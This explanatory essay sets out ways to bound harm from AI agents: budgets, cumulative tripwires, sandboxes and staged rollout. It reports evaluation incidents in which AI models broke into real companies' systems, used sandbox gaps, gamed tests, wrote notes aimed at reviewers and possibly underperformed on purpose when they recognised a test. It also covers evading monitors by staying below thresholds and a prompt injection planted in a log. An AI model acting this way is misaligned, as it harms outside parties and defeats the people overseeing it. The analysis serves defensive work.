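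Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered the software to find its settings. Each item sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, but the four features Apple first announced could together use 16 a day. At 16, the maximum ratio is nearly nine million. The system renewed the budget every day and had no lifetime cap, so the permitted total after a year was 5,840.

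Unused budget also carried over, so the budget was a token bucket with no maximum capacity. In an example from Tang and colleagues, someone uses no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The software can send ten of these emoji in one day's report and ten in the next, although the normal allowance is one emoji a day.

The daily loss of 16 was a maximum. One feature accounted for 10 of it but was not yet working on Macs, so the possible daily loss there was 6. On the version of the iPhone software the researchers studied, it was 14. Apple also sent the reports without user or device identifiers, which may make them harder to combine, though Tang and colleagues did not test this. But Apple could change the settings without telling anyone, and in a test version of its next iPhone software the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29.

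One way to keep refills from removing the cap is to budget the refills too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe software that gives an AI agent a fixed number of attempts at each step of a job. If a later step fails, the software can send the work back to an earlier one and restore the attempts for that step and those that depend on it. With a separate limit on repairs at each step, two steps could send work back to each other for ever while both counters still showed credit. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use a single repair count for the whole job, which never resets. They prove that

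total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the attempts allowed at each step)

where R is the maximum number of repairs. A job with three steps, ten attempts per step and two repairs can take at most 90 attempts. Anyone can work this out before the job starts.

### Keeping a lifetime total against an adaptive analyst

Privacy researchers have studied how to keep a lifetime total of privacy loss when an analyst looks at each answer from a database before deciding what to ask next and how much of the privacy budget to use on it. The standard rules for adding up privacy losses allowed the analyst to adapt the questions, but assumed that the number of questions and the privacy loss from each were fixed in advance.

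Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, introduced the privacy filter to remove this assumption. The filter starts with a lifetime budget ε and tracks the cost of each query. It lets the analyst continue only while

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ ≤ ε

Rogers and colleagues proved that this simple sum bounds the total even if the analyst chooses each query, and how much of the budget it uses, after seeing all the earlier answers.

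A more economical formula does not carry over so easily. Privacy losses partly cancel out over many queries, so for k queries of equal cost ε, the total is at most about

ε × √(8k × ln(1/δ))

except with a small probability δ. For 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01, the simple sum gives 100. The square-root formula gives about 10.5, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. But it assumes that k and ε are fixed at the start. An analyst who sees how the losses are falling can choose the next cost, or stop, at the most damaging moment. Rogers and colleagues showed that applying the formula to costs chosen along the way can give a false guarantee. They built a valid filter with a similar growth rate, but it permits somewhat fewer queries.

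In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied filters that track each query's privacy loss exactly instead of reducing it to one number. They modelled the analyst as an opponent who always makes the most harmful permitted choice. Such filters can let the total loss exceed the budget, except for very restricted kinds of query. But the researchers proved that, for the most widely used version, the total exceeds the budget by at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds.

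If an action budget charges each action for the most damage it could do, the sum of the charges limits the total damage, even against an adaptive optimizer. Charges that assume losses will average out don't guarantee that limit when the optimizer, or a shared event, can make many actions go wrong together. A privacy system can add enough noise to prove a limit on what each query reveals. A company could charge each purchase to the budget at full price, since it can't lose more than it pays, but it would then do less business than if it charged only the likely loss.

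### Limits without enforcement

Knight Capital, a large US stock trading firm, had a limit that might have saved it. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight order-routing servers, and on August 1, old code on that server became active again. That code had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code.

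According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Knight Capital server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitor that didn't display the limit or raise an alarm.

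A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to check a running total before an order reached the market. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate". The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that still set unreasonable thresholds, fail to make sure that temporary increases expire, or rely on separate controls without looking at the total. It advises firms to test regularly whether their blocks work.

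Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same fault in their own software. All 69 of their ready-made agent jobs declared a maximum running time, and the software displayed this limit before each run. But it checked the elapsed time only between attempts. One job with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default stopped it.

Enforcing the limits also showed that most of them were far too short. In 65 of the 69 jobs, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The test program needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt, so every test had passed, but real AI agents took a median of 48.3 seconds. Nobody had noticed the problem because the limits had never been enforced.

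For every limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If no test would fail, the limit is only nominal. They also keep the repair count in a permanent log, because a count held in memory would reset after a crash.

### The cost of refused work

Once a budget is used up, it blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones. In the purchasing simulation, a budget equal to the company's limit let through all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Many of the refused orders would have made sense, since prices were about to rise. After the burst used up the budget, routine orders stopped too, until the next refill.

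Halving the budget still let through 93% of routine orders. Doubling it left more room for the burst, but real losses then exceeded the company's limit in 33% of runs. The budget could double without changing the limit because the charges are set cautiously, but a larger budget uses up that margin.

An attacker who can't steal much can still use up a shared budget and stop everyone else from working. Dividing the budget protects some of that work. When a rogue team of agents shared a single budget with an innocent team, the innocent team completed 48% of its work. Capping each team at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. A cap of 5% per agent also reduced the amount that colluding attackers could move, from $459,000 to $200,000.

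People can also approve exceptions. In the simulation, an authority that could approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the routine work after a burst, but added $75,000 in risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler record these approvals in a separate account, so that the ordinary budget stays the same and auditors can see who accepted the extra risk. Approvals must be capped, because a person who approves every request removes the bound. The simulation probably overstates how much work is refused, since it never returned money to the budget after a refund.

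Stricter controls can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Du and colleagues compared RATION with a defence that restricts an agent to a few tools chosen in advance. On DTap, a large set of simulated workplace tasks, 11.2% of attacks succeeded against the stricter defence and 16.5% against RATION. But under attack, the agent completed 27.3% of its tasks with the stricter defence, compared with 69.1% with RATION and 65.7% with no defence. On AgentDyn, the stricter defence stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

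A hard stop can also waste work already under way, particularly if the next run has to start over. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the time limit for a handover. With a limit of 1,000 seconds and a reserve of 100, the agent must stop work after 900 seconds and use the remaining time to record what it has done. The agent's total time still cannot exceed 1,000 seconds.

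## Tripwires that halt the system

Unlike a budget, a tripwire lets ordinary work continue indefinitely, because it halts the system only when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. The protection therefore depends on the measurement changing when harm occurs.

### The four parts of a tripwire

A tripwire needs a measurement, an expected value to compare it with, a limit on how far the two may differ, and a response. For the credit agent, the company might count the credits granted each day, expect 400, allow a difference of up to 100, and cut off the agent's access to the payment system if the difference is larger. Any of these parts can fail. The company might count credits when the harm comes from promises of free repairs, or send the alarm to an inbox that nobody reads.

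Anthropic added a tripwire to its security tests in 2026, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during testing. The company had relied mainly on sandbox settings to isolate the models, according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Software now monitors for attempts to leave the test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. Because no attempts are expected, a single one is enough for the software to block the action before it takes effect, end the test and alert a person.

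Many tripwires can react only after harm has begun, like the delayed halt in the purchasing simulation. For these,

total harm ≤ harm possible without crossing the line + maximum harm per day × days needed to halt

Some responses also undo recent damage. ITmedia reports that Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and rolled back three days of training. But no response can begin until something crosses the tripwire's threshold, so a separate safeguard must limit the harm possible below it.

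### Memoryless and cumulative tests

A memoryless test checks each deviation separately, without using earlier results. It raises an alarm at step k when |r(k)| exceeds the threshold τ, where r(k) is the difference between the actual and expected values.

A cumulative sum test keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

At each step, the test adds the size of the deviation to S and subtracts a fixed allowance, δ. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from going negative, so a month of small deviations can't offset large ones later. When S exceeds τ, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Engineers set δ a little above the average deviation in normal operation, so that S falls back towards zero when nothing is wrong.

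Suppose the company tries both tests on the credit agent, with τ = 100 for each and δ = 20 for the cumulative one. After three ordinary days, the agent starts granting 50 more credits a day than expected.

| Day | Deviation | Calculation | S at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 + 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 + 25 − 20 = 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 + 12 − 20 = −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 + 50 − 20 = 30 | 30 |
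| 5 | 50 | 30 + 50 − 20 = 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 50 | 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 | 90 |
| 7 | 50 | 90 + 50 − 20 = 120 | 120, alarm |

The memoryless test never raises an alarm, because 50 is below 100 every day. The cumulative test raises one on day 7, after the agent has given away 200 extra credits, worth up to $10,000.

A small enough drift gets past either test. Under the memoryless test, the agent can grant τ extra credits every day, so the total after n days can reach n × τ. Under the cumulative test, S is always at least as large as the sum of the deviations minus the sum of the allowances. If n days pass without an alarm, S is still no more than τ, and therefore

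sum of deviations over n days ≤ τ + n × δ

The drift can use up τ once. After that, S is at the threshold and any daily deviation larger than δ sets off the alarm, so the sustained drift is at most δ a day. This bound has the same form as the token bucket's b + r × t, with τ as the capacity and δ as the refill rate.

Over a year, the memoryless test would let through up to 36,500 extra credits, worth $1,825,000, while the cumulative test would let through 7,400, worth $370,000. The company could reduce the loss further by lowering δ, but if δ falls below the normal average deviation, S climbs on ordinary days too and false alarms become routine.

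Both figures assume that the expected value stays at 400. If the company recalculates it from recent weeks, the expected value gradually follows the drift. Some monitors avoid this problem by using a frozen reference, such as the certified baseline in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026).

### An adversary who never sets off the alarm

Engineers usually judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argue that this reveals little about an adversary who adapts. They studied detectors that predict what each sensor in a water plant or power grid should read and raise an alarm when the real reading differs too much. Most of the earlier detectors they surveyed used memoryless tests, which judge each deviation on its own.

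They assume an adversary who knows the predictive model, the test and the line, and always stays just below the line. If the operators lower it, the adversary adjusts. The detection rate is then zero for every detector, so it cannot show which is better. Urbina and colleagues instead measure two things:

- the most deviation per unit of time that an adversary can cause without an alarm
- the average time between false alarms in normal operation

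One detector is better than another if it permits less deviation for the same frequency of false alarms. The researchers measure the time between false alarms because a low percentage can still mean frequent false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a test that runs every second would produce about 86 a day.

This way of scoring suits AI systems that learn under a tripwire, because it assumes they have already finished learning to avoid halts. If a halt reduces a system's reward, training will tend to favour behaviour that doesn't cause one, whether or not the system has any concept of an alarm.

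Urbina and colleagues tried the tests on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a controller closes a tank's inlet when the reported water level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so a hidden error of more than 0.3 metres can spill water. They ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With the memoryless test, large amounts of water could spill unless they set the alarm threshold so low that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative test prevented spills at a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

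The researchers consider that rate tolerable, but it means eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank and about 850 a day for a plant with 100 such tanks.

The results for acidity were less reassuring. Another stage of the plant adds acid to keep the water's pH close to 7, and a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. The researchers combined the cumulative test with three predictive models of different accuracy. An undetected adversary needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 under the best model, but less than three under the other two. Given enough time, the adversary could push it below 5 under any of the models.

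A more accurate expected value therefore gained a few minutes, which help only if something else checks the water in that time. One option is a second measurement that has to agree with the first. In recorded data from a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers, Urbina and colleagues found that predicting a signal using a closely related one reduced the possible deviation, provided the adversary controlled only one of the two. The cumulative test also outperformed the memoryless test on this data at the same false alarm rate.

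The system guarded by a tripwire can also reduce the damage. In a simulated power grid, an adversary secretly interfered with the equipment that keeps the frequency at 60 hertz. A controller that reacted only to the current error left the frequency permanently wrong. One that also added up past errors brought it back to 60 hertz, although the frequency could still deviate widely for a short time first. Neither controller prevented lasting harm when the adversary falsified the sensor readings.

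All these bounds fail if the adversary controls every sensor and every piece of equipment. The readings can then match the predictions exactly while the plant moves into a dangerous state. An AI agent that writes the only logs its monitor reads would be in a similar position.

### Monitors that follow an AI agent's whole path

Many monitors for AI agents judge each action separately, with no memory of earlier ones. An agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Each step can look acceptable even though together the steps leak data. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compares monitors of this kind with one that keeps a record of the agent's path.

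Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, several times each, and used 285 of the 357 runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one level to another. From "mild", for instance, the agent stayed at that level 74% of the time, rose to "elevated" 13% of the time and went directly to "violated" 13% of the time.

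If P is the table of these probabilities, raising P to the power h gives the chance of a violation within h steps. The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task and intervenes when the chance exceeds a preset threshold. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance stayed below 5% whatever level the agent started at.

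The other 72 runs served as the test. They comprised 38 with a violation and 34 without.

| Monitor | Violating runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| AI judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Path monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

On average, the path monitor gave its warning 3.7 steps before the violation. Showing the AI judge a little history made it more likely to judge any run unsafe, but not much better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones.

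Much of the path monitor's advantage may come from knowing the type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. Flagging every communication and data-handling run without watching the agent would have worked about as well as the path monitor, catching 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagging 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

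The definition of a violation also favoured it. The rules count any irreversible network action, such as sending an email, as a violation if the agent has already read sensitive data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their software could not check whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts first. An AI judge that correctly passed a harmless email would therefore be counted as missing a violation. The experiment shows that judging steps separately works poorly, but it is weak evidence for how much a record of the path adds.

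Another drawback of the record is that the data and tool levels can only rise, so the model predicts that every agent will commit a violation if it runs long enough. A cumulative sum avoids this because the allowance δ lets the total fall after harmless steps.

### Trading halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges have used tripwires for decades. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The halts give people time to find out what is happening and decide on a price.

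The evidence on whether trading halts help is mixed. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second automatic pause in an important futures market came just before prices began to recover. In March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted US stock trading on four days. On three of them the index closed more than 7% down, though it never reached the 13% fall that triggers a second halt. Nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without a halt.

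China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading pause at a 5% fall and a full closure at 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. One explanation is that investors rushed to sell as the market neared a threshold, before the exchange locked them in, which economists call the magnet effect. The two thresholds were also so close together that a little more selling after a pause could trigger a closure.

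A daily halt also doesn't count losses from earlier days, because it measures each fall from the previous day's closing price. Ten consecutive daily falls of 6.9% would halve the market without triggering it.

False alarms cause problems in any automatic system. Urbina and colleagues call responding to alerts one of the biggest open problems in their field, because a sudden shutdown or change of control can itself be dangerous. They argue that engineers should check whether the response keeps the plant safe even when the alarm is false.

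### Capability thresholds as tripwires

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling increasingly capable models. Many set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. The company tests its models, and if one crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

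Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the "level 3" protections in that policy, after tests found it might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define level 4, including its warning-sign tests, before any model reached level 3. By May 2025 it had set out broad thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed tests, and it called the 2023 policy outdated.

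Another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, compares the company's rate of progress with its own past rate. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to July 15, concluded that they had not reached it.

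METR, an outside evaluator, was less sure after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi's commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

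A threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the measurement doesn't show which side Anthropic is on. The answer also depends on whether all of the extra speed counts or only the part due to AI. METR attributes perhaps 80% of it to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, and counting only that share lowers the estimate to about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, nevertheless thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

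Other measurements have stopped being informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests or outputs. A tripwire that has failed silently looks the same as one that nothing has triggered, so operators need to set it off deliberately from time to time.

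METR's October review of a different part of the report, on whether models might act against their developers' intentions, also found that measurement was the main weakness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

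Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that recognised a capability test and deliberately did badly would resemble the adversary described by Urbina and colleagues, who knows the detector and stays below its threshold. But no one has a bound on the gap between a model's test score and its real ability comparable to the bound for a cumulative sum.

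The checks are also slow. METR's review appeared nearly four months after the July 15 cut-off. At twice the earlier pace of progress, that delay covers advances that would once have taken more than seven months. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Crossing the line also no longer requires Anthropic to stop. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with published safety goals, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, its chief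 executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might do little good if its rivals carried on. But a tripwire limits harm only if its response is certain, and Anthropic can change both the threshold and the response. The August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Rodriguez explains that the planned response to crossing the research threshold is to make the models harder to steal and to monitor all AI development inside the company. Those steps could make an accident or theft less likely, but the research would continue.

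## Sandboxes that limit what the system can reach

A sandbox puts some kinds of harm out of the system's reach before work begins, so unlike a tripwire, it doesn't depend on someone choosing the right thing to measure. For example, if the software around the customer-service agent shows it only the current complaint and order, the agent can't give away another customer's address.

Most sandboxes restrict a system in four ways. The system can read and change only certain files, often copies that are deleted when the job ends. It can contact only approved network addresses, or none at all. It holds only the credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that its job requires. It can use only a fixed amount of running time, memory and storage.

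The guarantee is a statement about these walls:

total harm ≤ the worst outcome possible with everything in reach

Like the other limits, a sandbox caps the damage a system can do whatever its aims, but only if the system can't reach anything the engineers think is blocked.

### Seven layers around an agent

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that read logs, restart services and change settings on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines. The design's first principle is that "the model is not a security boundary". It assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent tries to do.

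| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Gives each agent its own short-lived credentials, with no more authority than the person it is working for |
| 2. Authorization | Makes the cluster refuse forbidden changes, such as reducing a service to zero running copies |
| 3. Isolation | Runs code that the agent writes in a disposable sandbox without credentials |
| 4. Network | Blocks all connections except those to a short list of addresses |
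| 5. Tools | Sends every tool request through a gateway that checks its details and limits the rate |
| 6. Data | Keeps passwords on separate servers, so the agent never sees them |
| 7. Detection | Watches for forbidden behaviour and lets staff cut off the agent in one action |

Human approval for risky actions and a budget for each agent apply across all seven layers.

The layers overlap on purpose. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log to shut down a shop's checkout. One agent reads the log and passes a summary, as quoted data, to a second agent that plans what to do. If the second agent tries to shut down the checkout anyway, the gateway blocks the attempt, and if someone has misconfigured the gateway, the cluster blocks it.

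Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so the paper doesn't show how often an attack would get through. The argument also depends on the layers failing separately, but a team that misunderstands one rule may write the same mistake into several layers. The paper proposes a useful test of switching off the upper layers to see whether the one beneath still prevents the harm.

### Test models on the open internet

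In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth case in September, after finding runs its first search had missed.

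Each test asked a Claude model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in an outside testing firm's environment had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break through anything to get online.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and went unnoticed for about seven months.

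The first three incidents came from six runs, about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. Events this rare become likely when a company runs a hundred thousand tests.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It later revised this view, concluding that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

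Meta had a similar case. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that the testing firm, Irregular, called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that there was no sandbox escape. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Irregular ran that test too, and the model again had internet access by mistake, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Google said that Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company. Anthropic, Meta and Google, which compete with each other, were all exposed through the same supplier.

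Sandbox boundaries sometimes fail, as one did at OpenAI. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it, an incident the company rates as low severity. But when Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case where a model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. In the cases disclosed so far, misconfigurations have been a more common weakness than flaws in the sandbox itself.

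According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company used to rely mainly on configuration. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model itself look for ways out, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also check that each task is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another route.

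Shorter time limits might also have helped. The runs behind the four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an eight-hour limit would have ended all of them early, though perhaps not before the first break-in.

Extra layers help less if they share a weakness. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

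### How often models use a gap

In November 2026 Anthropic published the rates at which several models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
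|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

These figures measure how readily a model uses an existing gap. In a sandbox without gaps, all five would be zero. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a real improvement in the models, but a sandbox is supposed to work without relying on that.

Even the lowest rate is high for a system that runs many times. If each run had an independent 3.1% chance of using a gap, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. The real figure could be much lower, because a model should use gaps less often in ordinary work than in scenarios designed to require an escape.

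It could also be higher than the tests suggest, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic, in a separate set of audits, found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

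### Gamed work leaves by the approved door

Even a perfect sandbox has to let some output through, such as an answer, a purchase order or a piece of code, because a system that can output nothing is useless. Overseers approve what gets out, and if they use a score to decide what to accept, work that games the score can get out along with good work, without the system breaching the sandbox.

Suppose a coding agent works in a flawless sandbox with a copy of an online shop's code, but no network connection or credentials. It can affect the outside world only by submitting changes to the code. The shop runs automated tests on each change and installs any that pass.

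A shop asks an agent for a new program to calculate delivery charges and tests it on 12 sample orders. A correct program would handle every combination of weight, distance and discount. The agent instead writes one that lists the right charges for the 12 samples and returns zero for everything else, so all the tests pass. If the shop sends 3,000 orders a day that should each carry a $6 charge, it loses $18,000 a day once it installs the program.

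The agent had no access to the shop's payments, but the code it wrote gains access as soon as the shop installs it. An output takes on the permissions of whoever uses it, so a sandboxed system can have effects far beyond the sandbox.

A person reading the code would probably notice a list of 12 orders. They would have more trouble spotting subtler gaming, such as code that calculates most charges correctly and hides its failures by reusing the last valid result. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained could game its tests just by submitting code.

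An optimizer can also learn to game the review. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

The seven-layer design has the same gap. It lets agents propose changes freely because a person must approve each one before it takes effect. Podala Narasimha concedes that an agent could propose subtly harmful changes, and that the quality of the review is then the only control.

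Overseers can guarantee that an output is safe, whatever the system does, only if they can work out the worst output it could produce. If the system can answer only yes or no, they can examine both answers in advance. But a code change of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters, has more than 10¹⁹⁷ possible forms, too many to examine one by one.

Limiting the kinds of output a system can return reduces some risks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving users only specific results, such as a security alert or a patch that fixes a flaw. This makes it harder for a malicious user to steer the model. But the coding agent also submits patches, and the restriction can't separate a correct patch from a gamed one.

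More tests and closer review would catch more gaming, but overseers would again have to keep revising their metrics as the system found new ways to game them. The sandbox still makes all the work pass through a single channel, where overseers can inspect, delay or count it, although small faults in accepted changes can add up.

Rewarding a model for gaming its tasks can also make it more likely to try to break out of its sandbox. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with loopholes. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. The version from before this training misbehaved less.

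### A sandbox around a whole market

The opening in a sandbox is harder to guard when many agents work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that AI with the full range of human abilities may first appear as a network of specialised agents. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

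Researchers at Google DeepMind propose putting the agents' whole economy in a sandbox. Agents would buy and sell services in a market with no direct link to the open internet, real financial systems or critical infrastructure. Approved gateways would supply outside data, and people would check payments, code and messages before these took effect. The market would also have automatic halts, like those in stock markets.

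Each agent would have its own sandbox inside the larger one, with barriers between different parts of the market. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can email strangers. Together they could leak the records while each stays within its own limits, unless a barrier stops the first from passing the records to the second.

A sandboxed market still needs channels to the outside economy because its value comes from affecting the real world, but each channel can also carry harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem". They warn that the volume of work could overwhelm human checkers. If 1,000 agents each produce 20 outputs a day and each check takes five minutes, checking everything would take more than 200 people working eight hours a day.

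The market could also make bad work expensive. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent gains g by gaming a task and keeps that gain even if caught. With a bond of B and a probability p of being caught, gaming loses money on average when

p × B > g

For a gain of $50 and a 2% chance of being caught, the bond has to exceed $2,500.

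Unlike a wall, a bond depends on detection. For complex tasks, AI judges would decide whether the work met its contract, which gives agents another score to game. If agents learned to fool the judges and cut their chance of being caught from 2% to 0.2%, the bond would have to rise from $2,500 to $25,000 to have the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the judges would need protection from manipulation, and they recommend hiding monitoring details from the agents. They also want to test several market designs, starting with narrow uses.

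## Staged rollout to growing groups of users

Gamed work that gets out of a sandbox does less damage if it reaches few people at first. If the online shop with the faulty delivery-charge program had first tried it on 1% of orders, the shop would have lost $180 a day instead of $18,000 while it looked for problems. Many software companies release changes this way, and AI developers do the same with new models.

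### The steps of a rollout

1. **First group.** The company picks a small share of users at random, say 1%, and gives them the new version.
2. **Comparison group.** It picks another random group of the same size to keep the old version. A holiday or a price rise affects both groups alike, so a difference between them points to the new version.
3. **Stop measures.** Before launch, the company writes down which measurements can stop the release, such as crashes or refunds, and how far each may worsen.
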